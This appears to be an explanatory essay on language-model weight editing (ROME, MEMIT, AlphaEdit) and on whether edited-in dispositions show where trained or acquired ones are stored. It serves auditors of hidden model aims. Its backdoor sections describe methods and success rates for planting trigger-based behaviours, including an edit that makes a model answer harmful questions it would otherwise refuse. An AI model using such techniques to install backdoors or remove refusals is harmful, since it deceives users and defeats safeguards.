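# Dispositions implanted by weight editing versus dispositions acquired in training

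## What is a disposition in a language model, and how can a model come to have one?

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. How a model responds to an input depends on its weights, billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Developers normally change the weights by training the model. They run it on a great deal of text, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the output. In weight editing, someone instead chooses a few weights at a particular place in the network, computes the values those weights would need for the model to respond in some new way, and replaces the old values with the new ones.

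Weight editing and training can each give a model a new tendency. If an edit at one place in the network works, that might suggest the network stores similar tendencies there, including those acquired in training. Whether this inference is sound matters to people who audit models for undisclosed aims, because they want to know where to look and mostly test their tools on models that were deliberately given such aims.

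### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model that editing researchers often use, has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update for layer ℓ as

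h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_{ℓ−1} is the incoming vector, Attn and MLP are the layer's two kinds of component, and h′_ℓ is the incoming vector with the attention output already added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that every earlier component has added.

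Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention heads bring features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one token's stream, and an MLP layer combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Inside the block, a matrix W₁ expands the vector to a much greater width, a nonlinear function σ acts on each entry, and a second matrix W₂ brings the result back down:

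output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₂, the down-projection, is the matrix that the editing method ROME rewrites.

Weights differ from activations, which are vectors the network computes afresh for each input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which are typically inactive, from occurrent ones, which are currently active and would be encoded in a network's activations. A tendency that persists between conversations must depend on the weights, and activations can only show it while it is operating.

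Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read only the sum, not the separate contributions. In principle, components at quite different depths can therefore push the output in the same direction, which matters for any claim about where a disposition is located.

### Dispositions

A disposition in a language model is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The term comes from philosophy, where the standard example is a glass that would shatter if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a disposition by its stimulus condition (striking) and its manifestation (shattering). An object can have a disposition without ever showing it, so a glass that is never struck is still fragile.

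The obvious analysis of a disposition is a conditional, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Two of the standard counterexamples have close analogues in language models. Packing material keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile, and a filter that blocks a chatbot's worst replies likewise hides a disposition without removing it from the weights. Conversely, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone nearby hated the sound enough to tear the dish apart. Instructions in a prompt can similarly make a model act as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, got models to show odd habits just by instructing them to, without changing any weights.

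In 1997, David Lewis revised the definition of a disposition to require that the object have some intrinsic property B that, together with the stimulus, would cause the manifestation. For a live wire, B might be its free electrons. Philosophers dispute how well this definition handles cases involving packing material and styrofoam, but it implies that locating a disposition means finding B. In a language model, B is some fact about the weights, so locating a disposition means finding the weights that make up B. The definition does not require those weights to be few or close together.

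Behavioural tests can establish quite firmly that a model has a disposition without showing what inside the model produces it. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define a trait by a measure that assigns a score to a model's inputs and responses, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to one value across samples. The researchers deliberately leave the model's internals out of this definition to avoid describing models in human terms without warrant.

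### Values

A value is a broad disposition that favours some outcomes over others across many situations. The requirement of breadth comes from psychology, where Schwartz (2022) separates values from norms and attitudes because values transcend specific actions and situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics, with friends and with strangers. It is also a respectable position in philosophy that a desire is just a suitable set of dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses this position to argue that some AI systems can have desires, though the discussion below does not assume that they can.

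*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea testable by treating a value as a function from scenarios to actions. Each test case is a scenario with two possible actions. Two values recommend different actions, so the model has to act against one of the values.

It is unclear whether current models have values in this sense. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave 23 models forced choices and found that larger models had more coherent preferences, with fewer than 1% violations of transitivity (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in the largest. This is evidence that models choose consistently when asked to choose. But *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 realistic dilemmas and found only a weak match. A model's account of its own values is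 poor evidence of what it will favour when it acts, and its hypothetical choices may be too.

Four cases of increasing breadth will keep coming up.

- A single fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: Paris, is located in, France. The situation is a prompt with the subject and the relation, and the response is the object. Paraphrases count as the same situation. A prompt about Marseille does not.
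- A backdoor, which is a planted disposition that shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger might be an odd string of characters or a cue about who is asking.
- A behavioural habit such as flattery, which can show in nearly any conversation but always as much the same kind of response.
- A value. Honesty calls for different actions in a tax return and at a deathbed, so no list of responses will define it.

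Changing one of a model's values also seems to change others. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how much this shifted them on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted the spillover (a rank correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the activations that accompanied acting on them predicted it moderately well (0.45). Editing methods have mostly worked on facts, the narrowest case, whereas the worry about hidden aims is mostly about values.

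### Three routes

An edited-in disposition is one that someone installed by weight editing. For example, ROME makes a rank-one change to the down-projection of one preselected MLP layer so that GPT-J completes a prompt such as "Paris is located in" with a false answer.

A trained-in disposition is one that somebody installed on purpose by training. The usual means is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of texts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to give auditors something to find. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and they used two kinds of training data:

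- Transcript distillation trains a model on sample conversations that show the wanted behaviour. For each behaviour they used 3,000 such conversations, which they got from another model under instructions to play the part, plus 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the rest of the model's conduct normal.
- Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on generated documents that describe a fact or behaviour as real. Here, 40,000 documents per behaviour reported on fictional evaluations of an AI called PRISM-4 in which researchers had observed the behaviour. The documents describe flattery, say, and do not demonstrate it. The model nevertheless flatters when its prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4.

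Both kinds of training used a LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them. For each weight matrix W it adapts, LoRA learns a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, and the model then computes with W + BA. An 8,000 by 8,000 matrix W has 64 million entries, while an adapter of rank 64, the rank used in AuditBench, has about one million.

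ROME's change is also a low-rank addition, of rank one (one column vector times one row vector), so the two routes use the same kind of arithmetic and differ in how the location of the change is chosen. A ROME editor chooses the layer beforehand, whereas training spreads its changes over all the matrices that have adapters, in whatever proportions reduce the error.

An acquired disposition arises in ordinary training without anyone aiming at it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied example, and it is a habit rather than a value. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training moves the chatbot toward responses with high reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already found that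 such reward models sometimes score a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each response y to a prompt x by an exponential of its reward r and then rescales:

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · e^{βr(x,y)}

where π_base is the model before this training and β is how hard the training pushes. Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement with false beliefs correlates, among the earlier model's own responses, with that exponential weight. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, agreement earns one extra point of reward, and β is 1. The rate goes to about 54%. From a starting rate of 1% it would reach not quite 3%. A small bias in the raters can thus produce a marked habit that nobody wanted, provided the model was wavering to begin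 with.

That derivation assumes an idealised optimum, and real models develop less neatly. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families, ranging from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the public release. They distinguished two habits that most people had treated as one. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim swayed the base models more than an unreliable source's did. The second habit, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. An explanation of sycophancy as a product of training therefore has to specify which habit and which stage of training it means. These results come from multiple-choice tests on models of 7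 to 8 billion weights, so the split may look different in larger systems.

### Two gaps

Models such as those in AuditBench are model organisms, meaning that researchers plant a behaviour in them to study it or to test tools on it. Most of the models used to test auditors have trained-in behaviours, which, as Szablewski and colleagues point out, stand in for undesired behaviours that emerge naturally. Unlike sycophancy, these planted behaviours typically come from narrow fine-tuning of an already finished model.

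Applying a result about an edit to the dispositions auditors ultimately care about, those a model acquires over the whole of training, takes two inferences, and each needs its own evidence. The first is from edited-in dispositions to deliberately trained-in ones, and it may fail if training does not use the places in the network that an editor can use. The second is from trained-in dispositions to acquired ones, and it may fail because a behaviour trained in with a few thousand examples may be stored differently from one that developed over the whole of training.

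### What "stored at this site" can mean

A site is a specified part of the network, such as one layer's MLP weights or one attention head. When someone claims that a model stores a disposition at a site, they might mean any of four things:

- An editor can write it there. Changing the site's weights gives the model the disposition.
- An observer can read it there. The site's weights or activations carry enough information to tell that the disposition is present.
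- The model uses it from there. When the disposition shows in ordinary operation, the site does part of the causal work.
- Training put it there. The model came to have the disposition through changes that training made to the site's weights.

These come apart. Many researchers have checked a proposed location by editing it and watching the behaviour change, and Hase and colleagues object that such a check does not show whether an edit elsewhere would have done the same. Reading is weaker still as a guide to use, because a network can carry information that it never acts on. Use is also a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, and that this does not make it the only representation of refusal in the network. (Causal tracing, which restores activations one place at a time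 after corrupting the input, is an attempt to get at use.)

The claim about training differs from the others because it concerns the model's history. A disposition may operate from a part of the model that the relevant training never changed. Yao and colleagues cite work on OLMo-3, an open model, where a direction for sycophancy appeared very early in pretraining and remained unchanged in the finished chatbot. Later training may make such a model more sycophantic by changing other parts of the model that feed into that direction.

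A successful edit shows that an editor can write the disposition at the edited site. It is still unclear how much, if at all, this supports the claim that training puts dispositions of the same kind there, and what evidence would support that claim better. Auditors face a similar question about how far success at finding a planted objective is a reason to expect success at finding one that nobody planted.

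## How does weight editing install a new association or a backdoor?

The best-known method of weight editing is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues built it for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test an idea about where language models store facts, not as a practical way to retrain large models. In their first example, the model originally completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The edit aims to make it answer "Paris" by changing a single matrix in a single layer.

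MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the backdoor methods described below all build on the same basic idea, which is to treat that matrix as a memory.

### A matrix as a memory

The matrix is the MLP block's down-projection, from here on simply W. The vector that enters W is called a key, k, and the vector that comes out, Wk, is the value that the memory returns for that key. (Attention heads have keys and values too, but they are unrelated to these.)

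One matrix can hold several pairs of keys and values. Take two keys k₁ and k₂ that have length one and are at right angles to each other, and set

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column vector into a row vector. Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and k₂ᵀk₁ is 0. Multiplying W by k₂ gives v₂ for the same reason. Each pair contributes a rank-one matrix, so storing another pair means adding one more.

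In a real model, ordinary text produces far more keys than the key vectors have dimensions, so the keys overlap and W can only return roughly the right value for each. A natural choice is the W that minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs. ROME solves the problem of adding a new pair so that W returns the correct new value while the old values change as little as possible.

Anderson and Kohonen described memories of this kind in 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can count as such a memory, and applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Because the description is so general, we learn little about a particular matrix by applying it. An editor can use it to compute a change to W whether or not the model was using W to store facts.

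### ROME step by step

The editor first picks a layer. For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues picked layer 18 because, in causal tracing, the MLP blocks' effect on factual answers was centred there. The later steps use the chosen layer without testing whether it was the right one.

Next comes the key for the subject, k*. The editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. The words before the name affect this vector somewhat, so the editor averages it over a number of random openings. (Leaving the openings out cost Meng and colleagues about three points on their overall score.)

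In a GPT-style transformer, each token draws information only from the tokens before it, so the key at the last token of the subject's name can't depend on the words that follow. "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce exactly the same key at that token. The key therefore identifies only the subject, and the value has to encode both the relation (being located in) and the new object (Paris).

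To find the value, v*, the editor keeps all the weights fixed, replaces W's output at the last token of the name with an adjustable vector, and uses gradient descent (the same kind of repeated small adjustment that training uses) to change that vector until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. Because the rest of the network runs as usual, v* is whatever vector the later layers turn into "Paris", and nobody has to understand what its entries mean.

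Finally, the editor writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and W's current output. C = KKᵀ is the covariance of ordinary keys, which are the columns of K. It measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. L is a column vector and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row vector, so the update has rank one. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

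The formula follows from a standard least-squares argument. Let the columns of V be the values that belong with the keys in K, and suppose that W already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can. Then WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix should fit the old pairs as well as possible under the constraint that W′k* = v*. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint (a vector, which turns out to be L) and setting the derivative to zero gives

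W′C = VKᵀ + Lk*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W gives (W′ − W)C = Lk*ᵀ. Because C is symmetric, multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update above. Substituting that update into W′k* = v* determines L.

ROME's formula doesn't depend on the assumption that W is already a best fit, which may well be false, since nobody trained W to be one. Whatever W was before the edit, ROME's change moves its outputs on ordinary keys by the smallest total squared amount of any change that satisfies the constraint.

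### An example in two dimensions

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C be the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1), so that ordinary text uses the first direction more heavily than the second. The editor wants the edited matrix to return v* = (1, 3) for the key k* = (1, 1). W returns (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2).

C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), and its product with k* is 1.25. L is therefore (0, 2) divided by 1.25, or (0, 1.6). Multiplying the column L by the row (0.25, 1) gives an update with rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6), so W′ has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

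The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (1, 3), as the editor wanted. It also maps the common key (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4, and the rare key (0, 1) to (0, 2.6), a shift of 1.6. The edit therefore causes the larger disturbance to the key that seldom occurs in ordinary text.

The first row of W already gives the right first entry, so only the second row has to change, by amounts a and b that add up to 2. The total disturbance to ordinary keys is 4a² + b². ROME's split gives the minimum, 3.2, while an even split (a = b = 1) would give 5.

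The same algebra tells us what the edit does to any other key k:

W′k = Wk + s(k)(v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

s(k) measures how much k resembles k*, with less weight on the directions that ordinary text uses heavily. It is 1 for k*, 0.2 for (1, 0) and 0.8 for (0, 1). A ROME edit pushes the layer's output in one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on s(k).

The value of s(k) explains much of what edits do well and badly. A paraphrase that names the Space Needle produces nearly the same key, so it gets nearly the full push. Another tower's name may get part of the push by accident, and a prompt that describes the Space Needle without naming it might get hardly any.

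The update also leaves a mark on the matrix because all the update's rows are multiples of the same row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this property can help identify the edited layer.

### What the algebra leaves open

The equation W′k* = v* holds exactly at whichever layer the editor picks, but it only specifies that layer's output for one averaged key. What the model then writes has to be tested, because the key in a real prompt differs slightly from the average and later components also add to the residual stream. Attention must also carry the result from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

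Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 records, each built around a false statement. They counted an edit as successful if the edited model gave the false statement's object a higher probability than the true one. They made each edit separately, on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

- On the edited prompt, the new object won in 100% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 99.9% for GPT-J.
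- On rewordings of the prompt, it won in 96.4% and 99.1%.
- On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should have left alone, the true object still won in 75.4% and 78.9% of cases. Before any edit, the figures were 78.1% and 83.0%.

Plain fine-tuning of a single layer in GPT-2 XL also reached 100% on the edited prompt, but it cut the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict the weight changes, reached 99.1% on the edited prompt but only 65.4% on rewordings and 37.9% on similar subjects. ROME's achievement was to make the change carry over to rewordings without spreading as widely to similar subjects, which is harder than making a model repeat a new statement.

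These percentages come from a fairly lenient test, since an edit counts as a success whenever the new object is more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability was higher by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt and 63 on rewordings, so the effect weakens considerably even when the prompt still contains the subject's name.

The text that edited models write shows more clearly what has changed. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that it was near Loch Lomond, a detail that wasn't in the edit. After they edited the model to attribute the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, it described the game as a long-time standard for Microsoft Office. The edit had changed what sort of thing the game was, even though the objective includes a term meant to prevent this. Fifteen volunteers compared texts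 from models with 50 different edits. They were more likely to find ROME's texts consistent with the new fact than those from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but they found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

The edits also work in only one direction. Editing the model's answer about the Space Needle's location doesn't change which famous landmark it names when prompted with the city. Changing both requires two edits. ROME installs an association from a name to an output, and calling that a new belief about the tower would be an overstatement.

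The choice of layer affects how well an edit works. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject. At that token, they carried over to rewordings best in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. The peak doesn't mean that edits at other layers fail, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

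The best layer also depends on the method. When Meng and colleagues searched for the best single layer to fine-tune on the same kind of false statement, they chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the layers chosen for the two methods were therefore 17 apart, even though both methods changed the same type of matrix.

### Editing many facts

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles sets of edits about 100 times larger than earlier methods. It computes all the changes together and spreads them across several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) edited layers 5 to 10 of a LLaMA model, and reports that 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about nine hours.

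Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, and let the columns of R be the gaps between the wanted and the current outputs. MEMIT's basic update to a layer is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that MEMIT solves nearly the same problem as ROME. Both methods are designed to add new associations while preserving old ones. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT allows a shortfall and minimizes it along with the errors on old associations. In the two-dimensional example, with equal weight on old and new pairs, MEMIT's update would be five-ninths of ROME's, and the key (1, 1) would return about (1, 2.1) instead of (1, 3).

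That seems worse for a single edit but makes more sense with thousands, because there may be no matrix that satisfies every constraint exactly, and trying to force one could badly damage the old associations. Mixing different kinds of facts in one batch doesn't seem to cause extra trouble, since MEMIT's performance on a mixture of two relations was close to the average of its performance on each. The edits still work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two separate associations.

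When edits are made one after another, their small disturbances add up, and eventually the model loses earlier facts and stops writing coherent sentences. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by confining each edit to directions in the space of keys that ordinary text hardly uses.

Let K₀ hold a large sample of ordinary keys, and let P be the projection onto the directions that none of them use (the null space). If the editor adds ΔP to the matrix instead of Δ, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and so

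(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Every key in the sample returns exactly what it returned before, so the editor can choose Δ to minimise the error on the new pairs without trading old associations against new ones. Fang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the change and another on disturbing earlier edits in the sequence.

AlphaEdit couldn't make the edit in the two-dimensional example, because ordinary text uses both directions and leaves neither free. If ordinary text never used the second direction, the whole change could go there. Ignoring the penalty on size, W′ would then have rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), so it would map (1, 1) to (1, 3) and leave (1, 0) unchanged.

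In a real model, hardly any direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues sample keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much those keys use it, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers other knowledge only to the extent that the sample represents it.

Here is how the methods did on CounterFact after 2,000 edits in a row to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3:

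| | New object wins on the edited prompt | New object wins on rewordings | True object wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Fluency, scored by a measure that falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped by about 30% under ROME and MEMIT and by 2% under AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit did much better here, although the last column still fell by more than 20 points. MEMIT's poor results on Llama 3 don't hold for every model. On GPT-J, it reached 98.6% on the edited prompts and 95.5% on rewordings after the same number of edits.

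### Backdoors

An editor installing a fact can use a fixed name as the key. A backdoor is harder to install because its trigger can appear in any text, and the vector at the trigger's position changes with the surrounding words, so no single key will represent it well. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore used several keys for one trigger. It computed a separate key and value from each of 15 sample inputs containing the trigger, then solved for weight changes that fit the pairs, much as MEMIT does for a batch of facts. It also included the same samples without the trigger, together with the correct outputs, so that the model would handle normal inputs as before.

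The edits covered three adjacent layers, and each layer made up part of the gap between the current and the wanted output. Li and colleagues installed four backdoors in this way. When the trigger was present, the model would

- label film reviews as negative,
- classify news stories as sports,
- give Hungarian as a person's mother tongue, or
- write negatively about whatever topic came up.

The first three worked in more than 99.8% of cases in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and the fourth worked in 96% to 97%. Fine-tuning all of GPT-2 XL on 15 samples reached only 74% on the film reviews. Fine-tuning needed thousands of samples or more to come close to the rate from editing, and it reached 99% with the full set of 67,349.

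Behaviour on normal inputs hardly changed. GPT-2 XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test went from 44.5% to 44.3% after the edit, while fine-tuning on the full set of reviews lowered it to 31.6%.

The backdoor result is less impressive when the prompt contains no examples. In that setting, GPT-2 XL labelled only 57.8% of normal film reviews correctly, and guessing would get about half of them right, so the backdoor had little existing ability to override. The result with a few solved examples in the prompt is more convincing, because the model labelled 86% of normal reviews correctly both before and after the edit, and the backdoor still worked every time.

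Li and colleagues installed backdoors by editing layers 15 to 17 of GPT-2 XL and layers 5 to 7 of GPT-J. They based this choice on causal tracing, which earlier researchers had used to find the layers that matter for facts. They then tried the other layers of GPT-2 XL. The success rate was noticeably lower in the first 10 of the model's 48 layers and in the last 5, but it stayed close to 100% from layer 15 to layer 35, so it gives no real reason to choose one of those 21 layers over another.

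In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write backdoor edits for three small models without telling it where to make them, and it settled on the final layer in 17 of 18 runs. BadEdit worked badly in that part of GPT-2 XL, even though one of its backdoors was also a rule for mislabelling reviews. The difference may come from where in the text the edits act. BadEdit changes the output at the trigger's position, which can be early in the text, so attention in later layers has to carry the effect forward to the answer, and few later layers remain when the edit is near the end of the model. The 2026 edits acted at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer.

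That explanation is a guess, because the models also differ and the 2026 experiments didn't include BadEdit for comparison. Still, people and a language model have installed similar backdoors at quite different depths with success rates near 100%, and the depth seems to depend a good deal on how the edit works.

A trigger can also be a whole topic rather than a particular string. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) adapted ROME to create such triggers. Prompts about a topic tend to share a direction in the model's activations, and they used that direction to construct the key. This makes s(k) in the formula above large for any prompt on the topic, whatever its wording. They tried eight topics, including chemistry, ancient civilisations and pop culture, using 50 prompts for each. The edited model was supposed to answer any question on the chosen topic with just "No."

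They also edited a model to answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse, but only when the questions were about computer science. The edited model gave harmful answers to most of the harmful computer science questions in their test. This disposition is broader than the others so far, because a whole topic triggers it and the response is different each time. I think the edit probably switched the model from refusing to complying, and the model then used its existing abilities to write the answers, so the edit didn't need to contain them.

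### Has anyone edited in a value?

None of these edits installed a value. The closest attempt may be in *CounterMoral*, where Ripa and Davies (2026) tried to edit moral judgments. They borrowed the format of CounterFact, replacing the subject with an action and the object with a judgment. One edit, for instance, replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" as what cheating on an exam illustrates. In their main test, they made 1,200 such edits to GPT-2 XL, 300 for each of four ethical theories.

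They compared ROME with fine-tuning of a single layer and with a LoRA adapter. For ROME they used the default layer that came with their editing software, and did no causal tracing of their own. A score of 1 means that the model always gave the new judgment:

| | Original wording | Different verb | Different words for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
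| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME installed nearly every judgment, and most of them persisted when the verb changed. But when Ripa and Davies described the action in different words, such as "bending the rules during an exam", the new judgment mostly disappeared. They attribute this to the key, which comes from the original words for the action. Different words produce a different key, which the edit hardly affects.

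They also suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely across a model's weights than factual knowledge. I think their results are weak evidence for this. ROME's score of 0.27 is far below the 96.4% it reached on CounterFact's rewordings, but those rewordings keep the subject's name and so keep the key nearly the same. A fair comparison would test facts about the Space Needle with prompts that never name it. LoRA's better score shows that training can find a change that carries over to new wordings, but it doesn't show where the model's moral judgments were located before that training.

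A more basic problem with treating these edits as changes of value is that the tests measure which word the model puts after a short description of an action. A model that completes the sentence with "creativity" might still decline to help a student cheat, and Ripa and Davies didn't test for anything like that. They edited many separate judgments, each almost as narrow as a single fact.

It's possible that somebody has edited in a broad value, but none of these researchers did. A single rank-one update also seems poorly suited to it. The update adds a multiple of the same vector whenever a matching key appears, so the later layers would have to turn that one vector into whatever honesty, for example, requires in each situation. The edit that switched off refusals suggests that this can work when the model already has a general tendency that the edit can strengthen or weaken. It's an open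 question whether models have such a tendency for honesty, or for loyalty to a particular country, that an edit could use.

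## Does a successful edit show that the model already stored the behaviour there?

An edit to one layer can make a model answer that the Space Needle is in Paris. It is tempting to conclude that this layer is where the model keeps its facts about the Space Needle. Written out, the argument is:

1. Changing the weights at site S makes the model show behaviour B.
2. So S controls B.
3. So S is where the model stores B.

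The argument looks valid because the word "controls" changes meaning between the second line and the third. It could mean that someone can change B by changing S. A successful edit shows this, but it doesn't follow that the model already stored B in S. The word could also mean that S produces B when the model runs normally. Storage would then be a fair conclusion, but the edit doesn't show that S does this.

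Li and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to add a backdoor that made it call a film review negative when their trigger appeared in it. The model had no such tendency before the edit, so the edit's success can't have depended on the edited layers already holding the backdoor.

Edits to facts are less clear-cut, because the model already had an answer before the edit. Anyone who treats the edit as evidence of storage has to claim that the edited layer held "Seattle" and that the edit worked by replacing it with "Paris". That is plausible only if the same edit would have failed at a layer that didn't hold "Seattle".

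Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that S stores the fact, given a successful edit = prior odds × P(success | S stores it) / P(success | S doesn't store it)

Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that a given layer stores the fact, and that edits succeed 99% of the time at layers that do. If edits succeed only 5% of the time at other layers, a successful edit raises the probability that the layer stores the fact to about 69%. If they succeed 96% of the time at other layers, it raises the probability only to 10.3%. So we need to know how often edits succeed at layers that don't store the fact, which requires a way of locating facts that doesn't rely on editing. Editing researchers have mostly used causal tracing for this.

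### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced along with ROME, runs the model on the same prompt three times.

- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the researcher records its activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle" at the bottom of the network. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
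- In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites the vector at one token t and one layer ℓ with its value from the clean run. The rest of the network then continues as normal.

The tracing effect is the amount of probability that comes back:

effect(t, ℓ) = p(o_true | s_noise, r, v_(t,ℓ)) − p(o_true | s_noise, r)

Here o_true is the correct object ("Seattle"), s_noise is the noisy subject, r is the relation and v_(t,ℓ) is the restored vector. To compare effects across facts, Hase and colleagues divide this effect by the drop in probability caused by the noise, p(o_true | s, r) − p(o_true | s_noise, r). If restoring a vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, the fractional effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43.

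In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once because the effect grows with the number of layers restored. Hase and his co-authors restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and took the highest value across tokens to get one number per layer for each fact.

A high tracing effect means that the restored vectors carry enough information to bring back the answer. The weights at that layer don't necessarily hold the fact, since the layer may be passing on something it computed from its input. Meng and colleagues nonetheless used tracing to choose where to edit.

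### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing by averaging each over many facts. Both averages can be high in the middle layers even if the tracing and editing results for individual facts are unrelated. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two one fact at a time.

They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly, so that in each case the model had something to locate. They traced every fact, and then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. (Their numbering starts at 1, so 28 is the last layer.) They measured success by a rewrite score, which is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

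rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

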